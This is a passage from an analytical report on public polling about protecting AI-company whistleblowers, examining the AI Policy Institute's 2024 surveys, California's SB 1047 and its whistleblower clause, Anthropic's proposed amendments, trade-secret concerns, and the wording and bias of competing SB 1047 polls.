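The opposition figure for privacy comes from Robertson, and the one for political ads was calculated by subtracting the support and "not sure" shares in his report from 100%. Given the poll's effective sample of 384, the retaliation law was clearly less popular than the security rule, but its differences from the other three proposals could be due to chance.

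Support for the retaliation law held up better among Republicans than support for most of the other measures, ranking second of the five for them and fourth for Democrats. The questions on misinformation and political ads touch on election speech, about which the parties already disagreed. The security rule concerned a foreign enemy, and it had no party gap. Retaliation by AI companies was not yet a party issue in June 2024, so a smaller gap makes sense, though the poll is too imprecise to measure it well.

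A company might see some conflict between the two proposals with the smallest gaps, since one would require it to secure its models and the other would stop it from punishing an employee who takes information out. Because 80% supported the first and 69% the second, at least 49% of voters must have supported both. Those views are not necessarily inconsistent, because a spy stealing a model is different from an employee publishing a test report. However, a company could cite the security rule as its reason for keeping the test report from most of its staff.

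Respondents did not approve of everything AIPI asked about, so the 69% reflects more than a habit of saying yes to any question about AI. Only 45% supported federal funding to advance AI research and keep the country ahead, a proposal in Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer's AI policy roadmap, while 19% opposed it. Republicans were much less supportive of the roadmap's proposals than Democrats. For example, 73% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans supported training workers for the AI economy.

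### 80% against 24%

The headline finding of AIPI's release was about regulation in general. AIPI offered voters four broad approaches, from pausing AI as a whole to letting companies develop it freely. It reported that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying new models before release, and that "only 24%" preferred to let companies regulate themselves and face prosecution if people used their models for illegal activity.

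These two figures add up to 104%, even without counting voters who chose either of the other two approaches. Each voter picked only one of the four approaches, and rounding could account for a point at most, so the two figures cannot both be right.

AIPI may have offered the approaches in pairs, as it did in 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results of three such pairings. Voters preferred regulatory guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for no regulation was therefore 8% or 17%, depending on the alternative. If AIPI did something similar in 2024, the 80% and the 24% could come from different pairings. Voters might instead have been free to approve of more than one approach, or AIPI may have made a mistake. The release does not contain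 enough detail to tell which.

In any of these cases, the 56-point gap between the two numbers is not one side's lead over the other. Support for an option in a paired question depends heavily on the alternative. In the 2026 survey, 57% would have banned data centres from their community when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% when the alternative came with guardrails. The retaliation figure does not have this problem, because AIPI reported it as support for a single law.

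### A pollster with a mission

AIPI's May and June releases both end with a mission statement in which it undertakes to show that the public has good reason to worry about AI and wants politicians to regulate it. AIPI also wanted to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to pressure lawmakers to act. These aims gave it a reason to ask questions that would produce the result it wanted and to publicise the answers that fit, but they don't mean that it invented or altered any answers.

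The 3 May survey shows how much a pollster's choice of wording and answer options can affect the result. AIPI asked whether it would be a good thing "if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed", and 50% agreed while 33% disagreed. It also asked the same people whether progress should go faster or slower, offering only those two answers, and 83% said slower. A campaigner could truthfully quote either number, but the questions differ. "Slower" is a milder demand, and the second question also gave no option to people who had no opinion or were content with the current speed.

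AIPI asked about disputed policies in that survey more carefully, setting out what supporters and detractors thought and allowing people to answer "don't know". On cutting off Chinese companies from American cloud computing, for example, 61% were in favour, 10% were against and 30% did not know. If AIPI asked about retaliation in this way, voters heard an objection before answering, perhaps the one about trade secrets, and the 69% is strong evidence. If the question was a single sentence with no counterargument, the figure shows only that the idea sounds good. The missing toplines matter more than the margin of error because they would show how the question was worded.

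AIPI gave the June results to Politico as an exclusive. Robertson told his readers that the sponsor was "pro-regulation" and reported results that AIPI left out of its release. More than a third of voters still did not know whether they supported the Senate plan after AIPI had described it to them. Nearly three-quarters of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoured federal money for safety testing. The release instead gives the result of a question about priorities, in which 69% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans chose to require safety testing. Requiring tests is different from paying for them, and AIPI was entitled to prefer the first, but a reader of the release would not learn that the parties differed by some 35 points on funding.

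AIPI made a similar omission in May. It reported that 59% of respondents thought events at OpenAI strengthened the case for regulation, including 61% of Republicans and 64% of independents, but it gave no figure for Democrats. For the overall figure to be 59%, the Democratic figure must have been about 52% or 53%. It could be lower by chance, since the samples were small, but the omitted figure was still the least helpful of the three to AIPI's case.

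The best evidence in AIPI's favour is a check on its panels. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in 2023 the group paid YouGov, a large polling firm, to repeat a set of its questions with the same wording and target population, and that the results were close. YouGov also relies on people who sign up to take surveys, so the two could share some biases, but the check makes it unlikely that AIPI's respondents were unusually hostile to AI companies. The check cannot reveal a slant in the questions because YouGov used AIPI's wording. By 2026 AIPI was describing its work as independent research and said that it reviewed its questions internally for balance. Outsiders can test that balance only by asking voters about the same proposal in different words, as rival pollsters did with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

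## The August 2024 California poll: how far protection should reach, and what may stay secret

In June, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked Americans whether the law should stop AI companies from punishing employees who leak. In August it asked Californians more specific questions, because their legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, a bill on AI catastrophes with a whistleblower clause that one of the affected companies wanted to narrow. AIPI asked who the clause should cover and what those people should be able to report. It also asked whether companies should be allowed to black out parts of their published safety plans, which is as close as any known poll comes to weighing disclosure against company secrecy.

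### SB 1047 and its whistleblower clause

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) for a hearing on 18 June, the bill covered only models that took more than $100 million of computing power and more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, about ten times as many operations as the most advanced models of the time. Before training such a model, a developer would have to adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan stating what tests it would run and when it would shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;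 mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed on its own; or something comparably grave. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the protocols.

The committee opened its analysis with a long quotation from the two-week-old right-to-warn letter, but the bill's whistleblower clause protected only employees who told the state attorney general that a developer was breaking the bill's own rules. The attorney general could publish the complaint, or a summary of it, if that served the public interest. Wiener promised the committee that he would expand the clause, and he did. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions* describes a version in which employees could also go to the state Labor Commissioner and could report a risk of critical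 harm. Neither developers nor their contractors could silence or punish them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said she had helped add the protections because insiders reported that punitive nondisclosure agreements kept them from speaking out, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

SB 1047 would have done a lot for the safety tester whose company lawfully releases a model that helps people make biological weapons. The tester could have reported the danger to the attorney general as a risk of critical harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill would also have made the release unlawful, so the tester would have been reporting lawbreaking as well.

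When AIPI interviewed voters, the bill's 3 July text was current, according to the version history in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Legislators amended the bill on 19 and 22 August and passed it on 28 and 29 August. The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave enforcement to the attorney general, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained. They also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, a change that Anthropic had requested, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. The whistleblower clause remained largely unchanged and still covered contractors.

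In September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month. He objected in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection was not to the whistleblower protections, but the veto blocked them along with the rest of the bill.

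### What Anthropic wanted to change

Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer founded with a focus on safety, supported the bill's aims but not its text. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page list of amendments. It mainly proposed letting companies write their own safety protocols and holding them liable if a poor one led to a catastrophe, instead of having the state enforce standards in advance.

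Anthropic proposed limiting the whistleblower clause to direct employees of the developer who reported that the company had made false statements about its safety protocol or had failed to comply with it. Anthropic called whistleblower protections sensible and common in other laws, but thought the draft so broad that it could lead to "spurious 'whistleblowing' that leaks IP" [intellectual property]. It also feared that people would use the clause to disrupt companies over matters with little connection to catastrophic risk.

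Anthropic's first proposed cut would have left very little of the clause. Under its version of the bill, a company that lied about its protocol or failed to follow it would have broken state law, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already covers reports of lawbreaking. The tester would have had no new protection as long as the company followed its own protocol. Anthropic acknowledged the connection, writing that its proposal was in line with the Labor Code and not meant to limit it. In practice, the dispute was therefore about reports of dangers that break no rule, the gap the right-to-warn signatories had complained about.

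After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group on advanced AI, and a draft of its report seemed to suggest protecting reports of risky conduct only where the conduct violated company policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) objected that tying protection to a company's own promises would also discourage strong policies, because the more tests a company promised to run, the more violations its employees could report. Anthropic's 2024 plan would partly offset this, since a court would consider the quality of a company's protocol after a catastrophe, and a company with a weak one would be more likely to pay damages. But that only helps to the extent that managers expect a catastrophe and expect a court to trace it back to them.

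Anthropic argued that the words "any contractor or subcontractor" would cover everyone from data labelers to food vendors, possibly hundreds of thousands of workers, while the Labor Code covers only employees. This argument is stronger as an objection to paperwork than as a concern about secrets, because catering firms would have had to comply with a law on AI catastrophes even though caterers rarely know anything worth leaking. Other contractors know a great deal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models to find flaws and to evaluate their safety. It also notes that SB 53, the narrower California law of 2025, leaves contractors out. A clause limited to contractors who work on models or see test results would have met much of Anthropic's objection while still covering these people.

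On 21 August, after the Appropriations Committee had adopted many of its other amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It listed "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse" among several remaining issues, and thought the burdens from these issues would probably be manageable if the state applied the law with restraint. Neither letter gives an example of the abuse. In August 2024 the worry was a prediction about a law that no state had tried, though it may be well founded.

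### Four to one for broad protection

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) interviewed 1,000 California voters online on 4 and 5 August, between Anthropic's two letters. The stated margin of error is 4.9 points, which implies an effective sample of about 400. AIPI published the results in a press release titled "Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes".

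According to the release, 69% wanted broad whistleblower protections that cover contractors and any safety concern. 17% wanted narrow protections that cover only direct employees and breaches of the company's safety protocol. The remaining 14% presumably did not know or chose neither.

The margin of error on the lead between two answers to the same question is 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n). With 69%, 17% and 400 effective respondents, it is about 7.5 points, so the 52-point lead is far larger than chance would explain. This is also better evidence than the June result in one respect, because AIPI says voters heard arguments from both sides before judging the disputed provisions, and they had to choose between two proposals instead of approving one.

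The release does not include those arguments, though. If AIPI told respondents that broad protection might help people leak intellectual property, then 69% favoured it even after hearing Anthropic's main objection, and the result is also evidence of attitudes to secrecy. If the argument for narrow protection was only that the clause might burden companies, the poll did not test that objection. AIPI's summary also uses the labels "broad" and "narrow". If respondents saw them too, "narrow" may have put some of them off before they considered the details.

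The results for this question are identical to those for a different one. AIPI reports that 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurs and 17% preferred Anthropic's plan to hold companies liable afterwards. A match like this is quite possible by chance, and many respondents may have chosen the stricter option both times. A copying error in the release is also possible.

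The June poll also found 69% support for a national law against retaliation. The August figure does not confirm that result, because AIPI asked a different population a different question. The June proposal protected employees who leak to the public. AIPI's August summary does not specify who would receive the report, while SB 1047 protected reports to two state officials. A voter who supported broad protection in August may have imagined an email to the attorney general or a post on social media.

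The release breaks down support by party only for the bill as a whole, which 72% of Democrats, 62% of independents and 57% of Republicans supported. Those figures fit a sample of roughly 44% Democrats, 29% independents and 27% Republicans. With that mix, the 69% support for broad protection could come from 80% of Democrats, 70% of independents and only 50% of Republicans, or equally from 69% of each group. Most Republicans in the June poll supported protection, but the figures in AIPI's August release are not enough to tell whether a majority of Californian Republicans wanted it to be broad.

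### Who and what in one question

AIPI's two options differed both in who would be protected and in what they could report. Anthropic had proposed narrowing both, so combining the changes was reasonable if the aim was to test Anthropic's package. But as a measure of what voters want, the question covers only two of the four possible combinations.

| | Breaches of the safety protocol only | Any safety concern |
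|---|---|---|
| **Direct employees only** | Narrow option, 17% | Not offered |
| **Employees and contractors** | Not offered | Broad option, 69% |

A voter might think that employees should be able to report any danger, but that a company cannot be expected to trust every contractor as much. Another might want to protect everyone, including caterers, but only when they report that a company has broken its own rules. Either would have had to choose the closer option or say they did not know.

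The 69% that AIPI reported for the broad option doesn't show whether voters cared more about covering contractors or about protecting reports of any concern. Suppose 30% of voters wanted to protect employees and contractors who report any concern, 35% wanted to protect only employees who report any concern, and 4% wanted to include contractors but only for reports of breaches of the protocol. If everyone in the last two groups chose the broad option as the closer one, it would win 69%, yet only 34% of voters would favour covering contractors. These shares are invented, and invented shares in which voters cared mainly about contractors could fit the 69% equally well.

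California's SB 53 protects reports of some lawful dangers but excludes contractors, so it falls at least partly in the top right box of the table. AIPI's August poll did not offer that option, so legislators could not have learned from it whether voters would accept such a compromise.

AIPI's broad option, "any concerns about safety," also covers much more than the bill it was meant to defend. SB 1047 protected reports of violations and of risks of critical harm, which in the main cases meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. An employee who believed that a chatbot was giving teenagers dangerous dieting advice would have a safety concern, but probably not one that the bill covered. So some of the 69% may have wanted more than SB 1047 offered, while others may have wanted what it offered and thought this option described it.

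### What companies may black out

AIPI also found that 51% of voters thought companies should not be able to redact information in the safety protocols they had to make public, while 25% thought they should. The other 24% gave neither answer, compared with 14% on the whistleblower question. The 26-point lead has a margin of error of about 8 points, so opponents of redaction clearly outnumbered supporters. It is less certain that they were a majority, because their true share could plausibly be as low as 46%.

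AIPI presented redaction as a change that would weaken an existing provision. The June version of the bill, however, required developers to give their protocols to the Frontier Model Division. In July, Anthropic proposed that they instead publish a version "redacted as appropriate" and keep a copy for five years. This would have let the public see more than before but ended the state's automatic access to the full text. Voters who wanted publication without redactions seem to have wanted more openness than either Anthropic or the June bill proposed.

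This is the closest available measure of how voters weigh disclosure against secrecy, because they had to choose between the public's interest in seeing a document and a company's wish to withhold part of it. AIPI's summary does not specify what the company wanted to withhold. If respondents imagined a company blacking out embarrassing failures, they had good reason to object. But a protocol might also reveal the exact questions a company uses to test whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, and which of those questions its safeguards fail to block. Many of the same voters would presumably want those details blacked out.

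The question also concerns a company's legal duty, whereas whistleblower protection concerns an employee's decision. If the law requires publication, the legislature has decided in advance which documents the public should see, and the company's lawyers can prepare them. A whistleblower decides alone, may be mistaken about the danger and may take more material than the warning requires. A voter could therefore want companies to publish everything and still think employees should respect their contracts, while another could accept redactions because an employee could tell the attorney general what was under them.

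In AIPI's poll, 69% of voters wanted broad whistleblower protection and 51% opposed redaction, so at least 18% wanted the protection without opposing redaction. Some of that group were no doubt unsure about redaction, but treating the 51% as the share of Californians who put disclosure ahead of trade secrets would misrepresent them.

### The argument over trade secrets

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without paying to train it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights and algorithms by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. The public also has an interest in secrecy, because an employee who published evidence of a dangerous capability might help a criminal or a foreign government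 reproduce it.

OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between "raising concerns and revealing company trade secrets". When it published its Raising Concerns Policy in January 2026, it told employees that they could raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy, and could report to government agencies. Confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. OpenAI cites the importance of its technology to national security as a reason for the ban.

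OpenAI's distinction works well enough for an employee who thinks the company is moving too fast, but badly for a safety tester whose concern rests on test results that the company will probably call a trade secret. Without those results, the tester can give an official only an opinion. Critics of the right-to-warn letter complained that its signatories alleged very little, and a rule that permits concerns but forbids evidence will tend to produce letters like that. OpenAI's exception for protected disclosures helps only when the law protects the disclosure.

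Federal law has its own compromise, a trade-secret immunity (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) that protects people from prosecution and lawsuits for confidential disclosures to an official or an attorney about a suspected violation of law. Because suspicion is enough, an employee who honestly reports fraud and turns out to be wrong should still have immunity.

The immunity depends on what the law forbids, so a new safety law can widen it without amending it. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, a developer that ignored its own safety protocol would have been violating state law, and an employee could have given an official the confidential test results that proved it. The immunity covers only liability for revealing the secret, so a ban on retaliation would still be needed to stop the employer from firing the employee.

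Companies pressed the trade-secret argument again when Wiener returned with SB 53 in 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that AI companies had urged Wiener's team to consider the economic and public-relations harm from shielding insiders who might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi partly agreed, saying that the more people the law protects, the more of them will use it unfairly. He said the sponsors wanted to protect the public while taking the companies' trade-secret concerns seriously.

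Legislators narrowed the bill in the first week of September, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September. It is hard to establish who asked for which wording. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, his office declined to name the people involved, and the legislature does not publish records of who changes a bill. Gandhi's account is therefore the best available evidence of what the companies wanted, though Gandhi defended the result.

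Critics of the narrowing wanted broader protection without denying that AI companies have real secrets. The Signals Network, a whistleblower support group, argued that the widest definition of a whistleblower protects both the people who speak up and the people a technology affects. San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. Aircraft and car makers also have trade secrets, and Congress evidently thought such laws were workable for them. The comparison is imperfect because stolen model weights can be used with only computers, while stolen aircraft designs are of little use without a factory.

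Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, saw whistleblowing as a remedy for secrecy well before the OpenAI scandal. Her *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is mainly about discrimination by algorithms. Courts had let companies withhold the source code of software that helped to convict defendants, and people who never saw a job advertisement could not know that an algorithm had hidden it from them. Outsiders can hardly challenge a system they cannot inspect, so Katyal looked to insiders such as Christopher Wylie. He risked a lawsuit over his nondisclosure agreement to reveal that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from some 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed. Today's immunity for confidential reports would not cover Wylie's disclosure, because he went to the press.

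### Broad protection, few recipients

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a way to give each side most of what it wants. Its proposal would protect anyone who believes in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has not broken a law. It would cover contractors and unpaid advisers, since independent testers may be the first to notice a new risk. It would make any contract that waives these rights unenforceable, so a company could not use a standard nondisclosure agreement to remove the protection.

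To protect trade secrets, the law could require people to report to a designated government office or hotline that can handle sensitive information securely. The institute suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as a natural choice if the bureau kept collecting reports from AI developers. A tester could then hand over the full results without revealing them to competitors.

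This arrangement depends on the office being competent and discreet. The June version of SB 1047 let the attorney general publish a complaint in the public interest, which a company might consider little safer than a leak. Employees worry that the office may receive a report and do nothing. The right-to-warn signatories wanted to be able to go public when other routes failed, and a law that protects only reports to the government would not cover that.

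Voters may well favour such a compromise, but AIPI did not ask about it. Its August question varied who could report and what they could report, whereas the lawyers would limit who could receive the reports. In June, AIPI asked about reports to the public and did not compare them with reports to anyone else.

### A question that would measure the trade-off

No pollster appears to have put trade secrets to voters in a question about employees who disclose information. A well-designed question would state the cost of disclosure, make clear that the company has broken no law and change one detail at a time. Each respondent could read one randomly chosen version of this:

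> Suppose an employee of an AI company believes that one of its products could seriously harm the public. The company has not broken any law. The employee gives **[recipient]** **[information]**. Some people say the law should stop the company from firing or suing the employee, because the public might not learn of the danger in any other way. Others say the company should be free to fire or sue the employee, because companies need to keep confidential information from competitors. Which view is closer to your own, or are you not sure?

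The recipient would be "the state attorney general, in confidence", "an independent safety organisation, in confidence" or "the public, by posting it online". The information would be "a warning that contains no confidential details", "confidential results of the company's safety tests" or "confidential test results and technical details that competitors could use". Combining each recipient with each kind of information gives nine versions. The pollster should randomise the order of the two arguments and avoid the loaded words "whistleblower", "leak" and "retaliate".

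If support fell sharply only when the employee went public, voters would agree with the Institute for Law & AI that a secure channel resolves most of the conflict. If it fell just as sharply when competitors could use the details, even in a confidential report to the attorney general, they would side with the companies. A separate experiment could replace "employee" with "contractor" to settle whether voters want contractors protected, which AIPI combined with another question in August.

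Such a poll would cost more than AIPI's. Comparing the three recipients means dividing the sample into three groups, and with an effective sample of 400, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be about 12 points. Reducing that to 6 points would take about 1,600 effective respondents. In AIPI's August poll, 1,000 interviews gave about the same precision as 400 random ones. At that rate, the pollster would need roughly 4,000 interviews, and more to find out whether Democrats and Republicans react differently to the same disclosure.

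## Competing polls on SB 1047, a bill with whistleblower protections

No pollster asked voters to weigh an AI employee's warning against a company's secrets, but several asked about SB 1047 as a whole between May and September 2024. One reported 28% support and another 78%. Although the bill contained a whistleblower clause, the higher figures probably don't measure support for protecting AI whistleblowers. None of the pollsters' published descriptions of the bill mentions the clause, and most voters probably knew little about the bill beyond what the pollster had just told them.

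### The polls and their sponsors

In California, advocacy groups can co-sponsor a bill by helping to write and promote it, and two of SB 1047's co-sponsors commissioned polls. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports 77% support among voters reached by phone, email and text message. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety paid for it, according to The American Prospect, a liberal magazine. The other co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, commissioned YouGov to survey registered voters nationwide, and its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports 78% support.

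AIPI, which supported the bill but was not a co-sponsor, polled Californians about it three times over the summer. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the full wording of the July poll, in which 59% were in favour. Support was 65% in early August and 70% late that month. In September AIPI ran a fourth poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

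The polling firm Bold Decision conducted the only poll that found more opposition than support. Its memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), does not name the client. The American Prospect attributed the poll to the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that was promoting the results before the final votes. A Chamber representative defended the poll's wording when the magazine asked about it. The Chamber almost certainly paid for the poll, though neither the memo nor the article explicitly says so.

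| Poll | Behind it | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose | Whistleblower question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% | not published | None published |
| AIPI, July | AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | None |
| AI Policy Institute, August | AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% | Yes, separate from the bill question |
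| Rosenblatt, Bold Decision | California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | None published |
| Economic Security Project Action, YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% | 12% | None |
| AIPI and Ball | AIPI and Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | None published |

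Differences in sampling cannot explain this range. AIPI and Bold Decision each interviewed about 1,000 Californians online within the same nine days but found support levels 37 points apart. Chance would account for about 7 points even if Bold Decision's effective sample were only 400, as AIPI's was. Binder and YouGov surveyed different populations by different methods, but they described the bill in almost the same way and got results one point apart.

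### What respondents read

| Poll | Description of the bill | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research and YouGov | Companies must "test for safety risks before releasing" their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" | An unsafe system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons | None |
| AIPI, July | Companies must "conduct safety tests" and face liability for catastrophic harm if they took too few precautions | Future models may aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | It would "needlessly create red tape" and push companies out of California |
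| Rosenblatt, Bold Decision | A new state agency would "determine how AI models can be developed" | None | Small startups could pay tens of millions in fines, and companies might leave with their jobs |
| AIPI and Ball | Developers must meet requirements that include "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance", under a new state board | Future models may aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | It could centralise power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI |

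The Binder and YouGov description of the bill gives respondents little to object to. The company only has to act if its own tests reveal a danger, the safeguards only have to be reasonable, and the description includes the possible disasters. Respondents heard nothing about cost or a new state body. After Binder told them more about the bill's core provisions, support rose to 82%.

YouGov also asked whether Governor Newsom should sign or reject the bill. With no "not sure" option, 80% said sign and 20% said reject. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) used the 80% figure in its headline. Approval was 2 points higher than in the previous question and disapproval was 8 points higher, so most of the undecided 10% apparently chose rejection when forced to choose. In July, AIPI asked Californians whether Newsom should sign the bill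 and let them answer "not sure". Only 52% wanted him to sign, 14% wanted a veto, and 34% were not sure.

The same press release presents Binder's 77% as consistent with the national result. But the two pollsters described the bill in nearly identical words, so their agreement shows only that this description reliably produces about that much support. It is little evidence of how people would respond to a different description.

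### The "push poll" charge

Bold Decision's respondents read two paragraphs praising AI before the question on SB 1047. One stated that experts thought AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, though the state has only about 18 million jobs in total. After this, 80% said it was very or somewhat important for California to lead the industry, and the next question described a bill that might drive the industry away.

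In August 2024 The American Prospect published the question's wording under a headline calling the survey a push poll. Wiener, the bill's author, also called it a push poll and said of the question, "It describes a made-up bill no one is authoring." A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill called the question badly biased and was surprised that it produced only 46% opposition. The Chamber's representative, Denise Davis, replied that the question came directly from the bill's language and highlighted the financial penalties.

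Her defence holds for part of the question. In early August the bill still included a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and penalties for developers. But a company that reached the bill's $100 million threshold for training a model would not be a small startup, and Brookings says the bill's opponents misrepresented which developers it covered. Mentioning the agency first was also shrewd, because of the eight parts of the bill that AIPI had tested in July, the Frontier Model Division had the lowest support, at 53%, and the highest opposition, at 13%.

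"Push poll" is still the wrong name for Bold Decision's survey, which looks more like message testing, in which a campaign tries out arguments to learn which ones work. AAPOR (2022), the professional body for American pollsters, reserves "push poll" for political telemarketing disguised as research, often with one or two hostile questions put to many thousands of people whose answers nobody intends to analyse. Bold Decision interviewed about as many people as an ordinary survey does, asked about AI more broadly, and put its name on the results. AAPOR considers message testing legitimate, even when the arguments are negative, but holds it to the same ethical standards as other polls, including that it not make false or misleading statements. The survey's line about small startups is false or misleading, so it doesn't meet those standards.

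Message testing can show a lobby that an attack works on people who hear no reply, but it does not measure what voters think of the bill. Rosenblatt's memo nonetheless reports in a heading that 46% oppose SB 1047. The Chamber got the result into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full poll.

The co-sponsors' polls have a milder form of the same weakness. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, called the Chamber's poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Three weeks later she celebrated the YouGov result. That poll's description of the bill was more accurate than the Chamber's but just as one-sided, because it included no argument against the bill.

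### A wording agreed with an opponent

AIPI's July question included arguments from both sides, and the strategist who condemned the Chamber's wording thought AIPI's was much fairer. Critics nevertheless objected to polling that showed wide support for the bill. AIPI cites that criticism as background to the joint poll but does not name the critics or explain their objections.

The wording of the July poll is open to objection. Respondents read that the bill would make companies test their models and hold them liable if they were careless, but not that it would create a regulator. Some of the space for opponents' arguments went to the charge that supporters were "fear mongering", which is more an insult than a reason to vote no. AIPI's publicity was also careless. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* states that support was "even higher"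 among independents, at 51%, although the overall figure was 59%. It leaves out the 44% of Republicans who supported the bill. AIPI's crosstabs imply that only about one respondent in eight worked in tech, so the 64% support among tech workers has a margin of error of around 14 points.

Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, was sceptical of AI regulation. He and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the September questions together. Their description of the bill included the audits, the state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It also included opponents' argument that open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, was essential for competition and even for safety research.

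Support was 62%, with 25% opposed. Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) supported the bill. Overall support was only 3 points below AIPI's early August result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new wording may explain part of the 8-point drop from late August, though the legislature had also passed the bill in the meantime. Either way, AIPI's earlier majorities did not depend on its choice of words, and the Chamber's 28% is a poor guide to how Californians react when they hear both sides.

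Support weakened as respondents heard more, however:

- On the first question, supporters led by 37 points.
- After a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents, a lead of 26 points. The opponents now also argued that lawmakers should concentrate on current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government.
- When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. The lead was 15 points, and the supporters no longer had a majority.

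Those names also nearly erased the party gap, which was 15 points on the first question. With the names attached, 50% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans sided with the bill's supporters. The list put Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump that summer, in favour and Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House Speaker, against, so people who followed their party's best-known figures had reason to switch sides. The gap also differed between polls, from 9 points in Binder's May poll to 27 in AIPI's July poll, and a party gap on AI whistleblowers could be just as unstable.

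The pollsters also got contrasting answers on whether California should act. Bold Decision found that 51% thought AI safety policy was best made at the federal level, while 25% preferred the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI. The results are compatible because a person can prefer a national law and still want a state law in its absence, so either result could mislead if quoted alone.

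Even with Ball's agreement, the joint wording was not neutral in every respect. Respondents read the supporters' case just before answering, whereas in July they had read the opponents' case last. The first question also omitted the claim about jobs and companies leaving the state, which the Chamber evidently considered its best argument. A pollster could test both effects by reversing the order for half the sample and adding the jobs argument for some respondents.

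### From the bill to its whistleblower clause

The joint poll is the fairest one on the bill, but AIPI's summary of it reports no question about whistleblowers, so it offers no direct evidence about the whistleblower clause. The July poll is more helpful because AIPI asked about eight parts of the bill separately. Whistleblower protection was not one of them, but the results show that support for one part of the bill can differ considerably from support for the whole.

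| Part of the bill, July | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 74% | 5% | 20% | 17 points |
| Cybersecurity, testing and risk management | 73% | 9% | 18% | 17 points |
| Emergency shutdown | 73% | 6% | 20% | 9 points |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 70% | 9% | 20% | 17 points |
| Tests for the ability to cause catastrophe | 67% | 11% | 22% | 16 points |
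| Cloud companies track who builds AI models | 59% | 11% | 31% | 21 points |
| Public cloud computing for research | 54% | 11% | 35% | 18 points |
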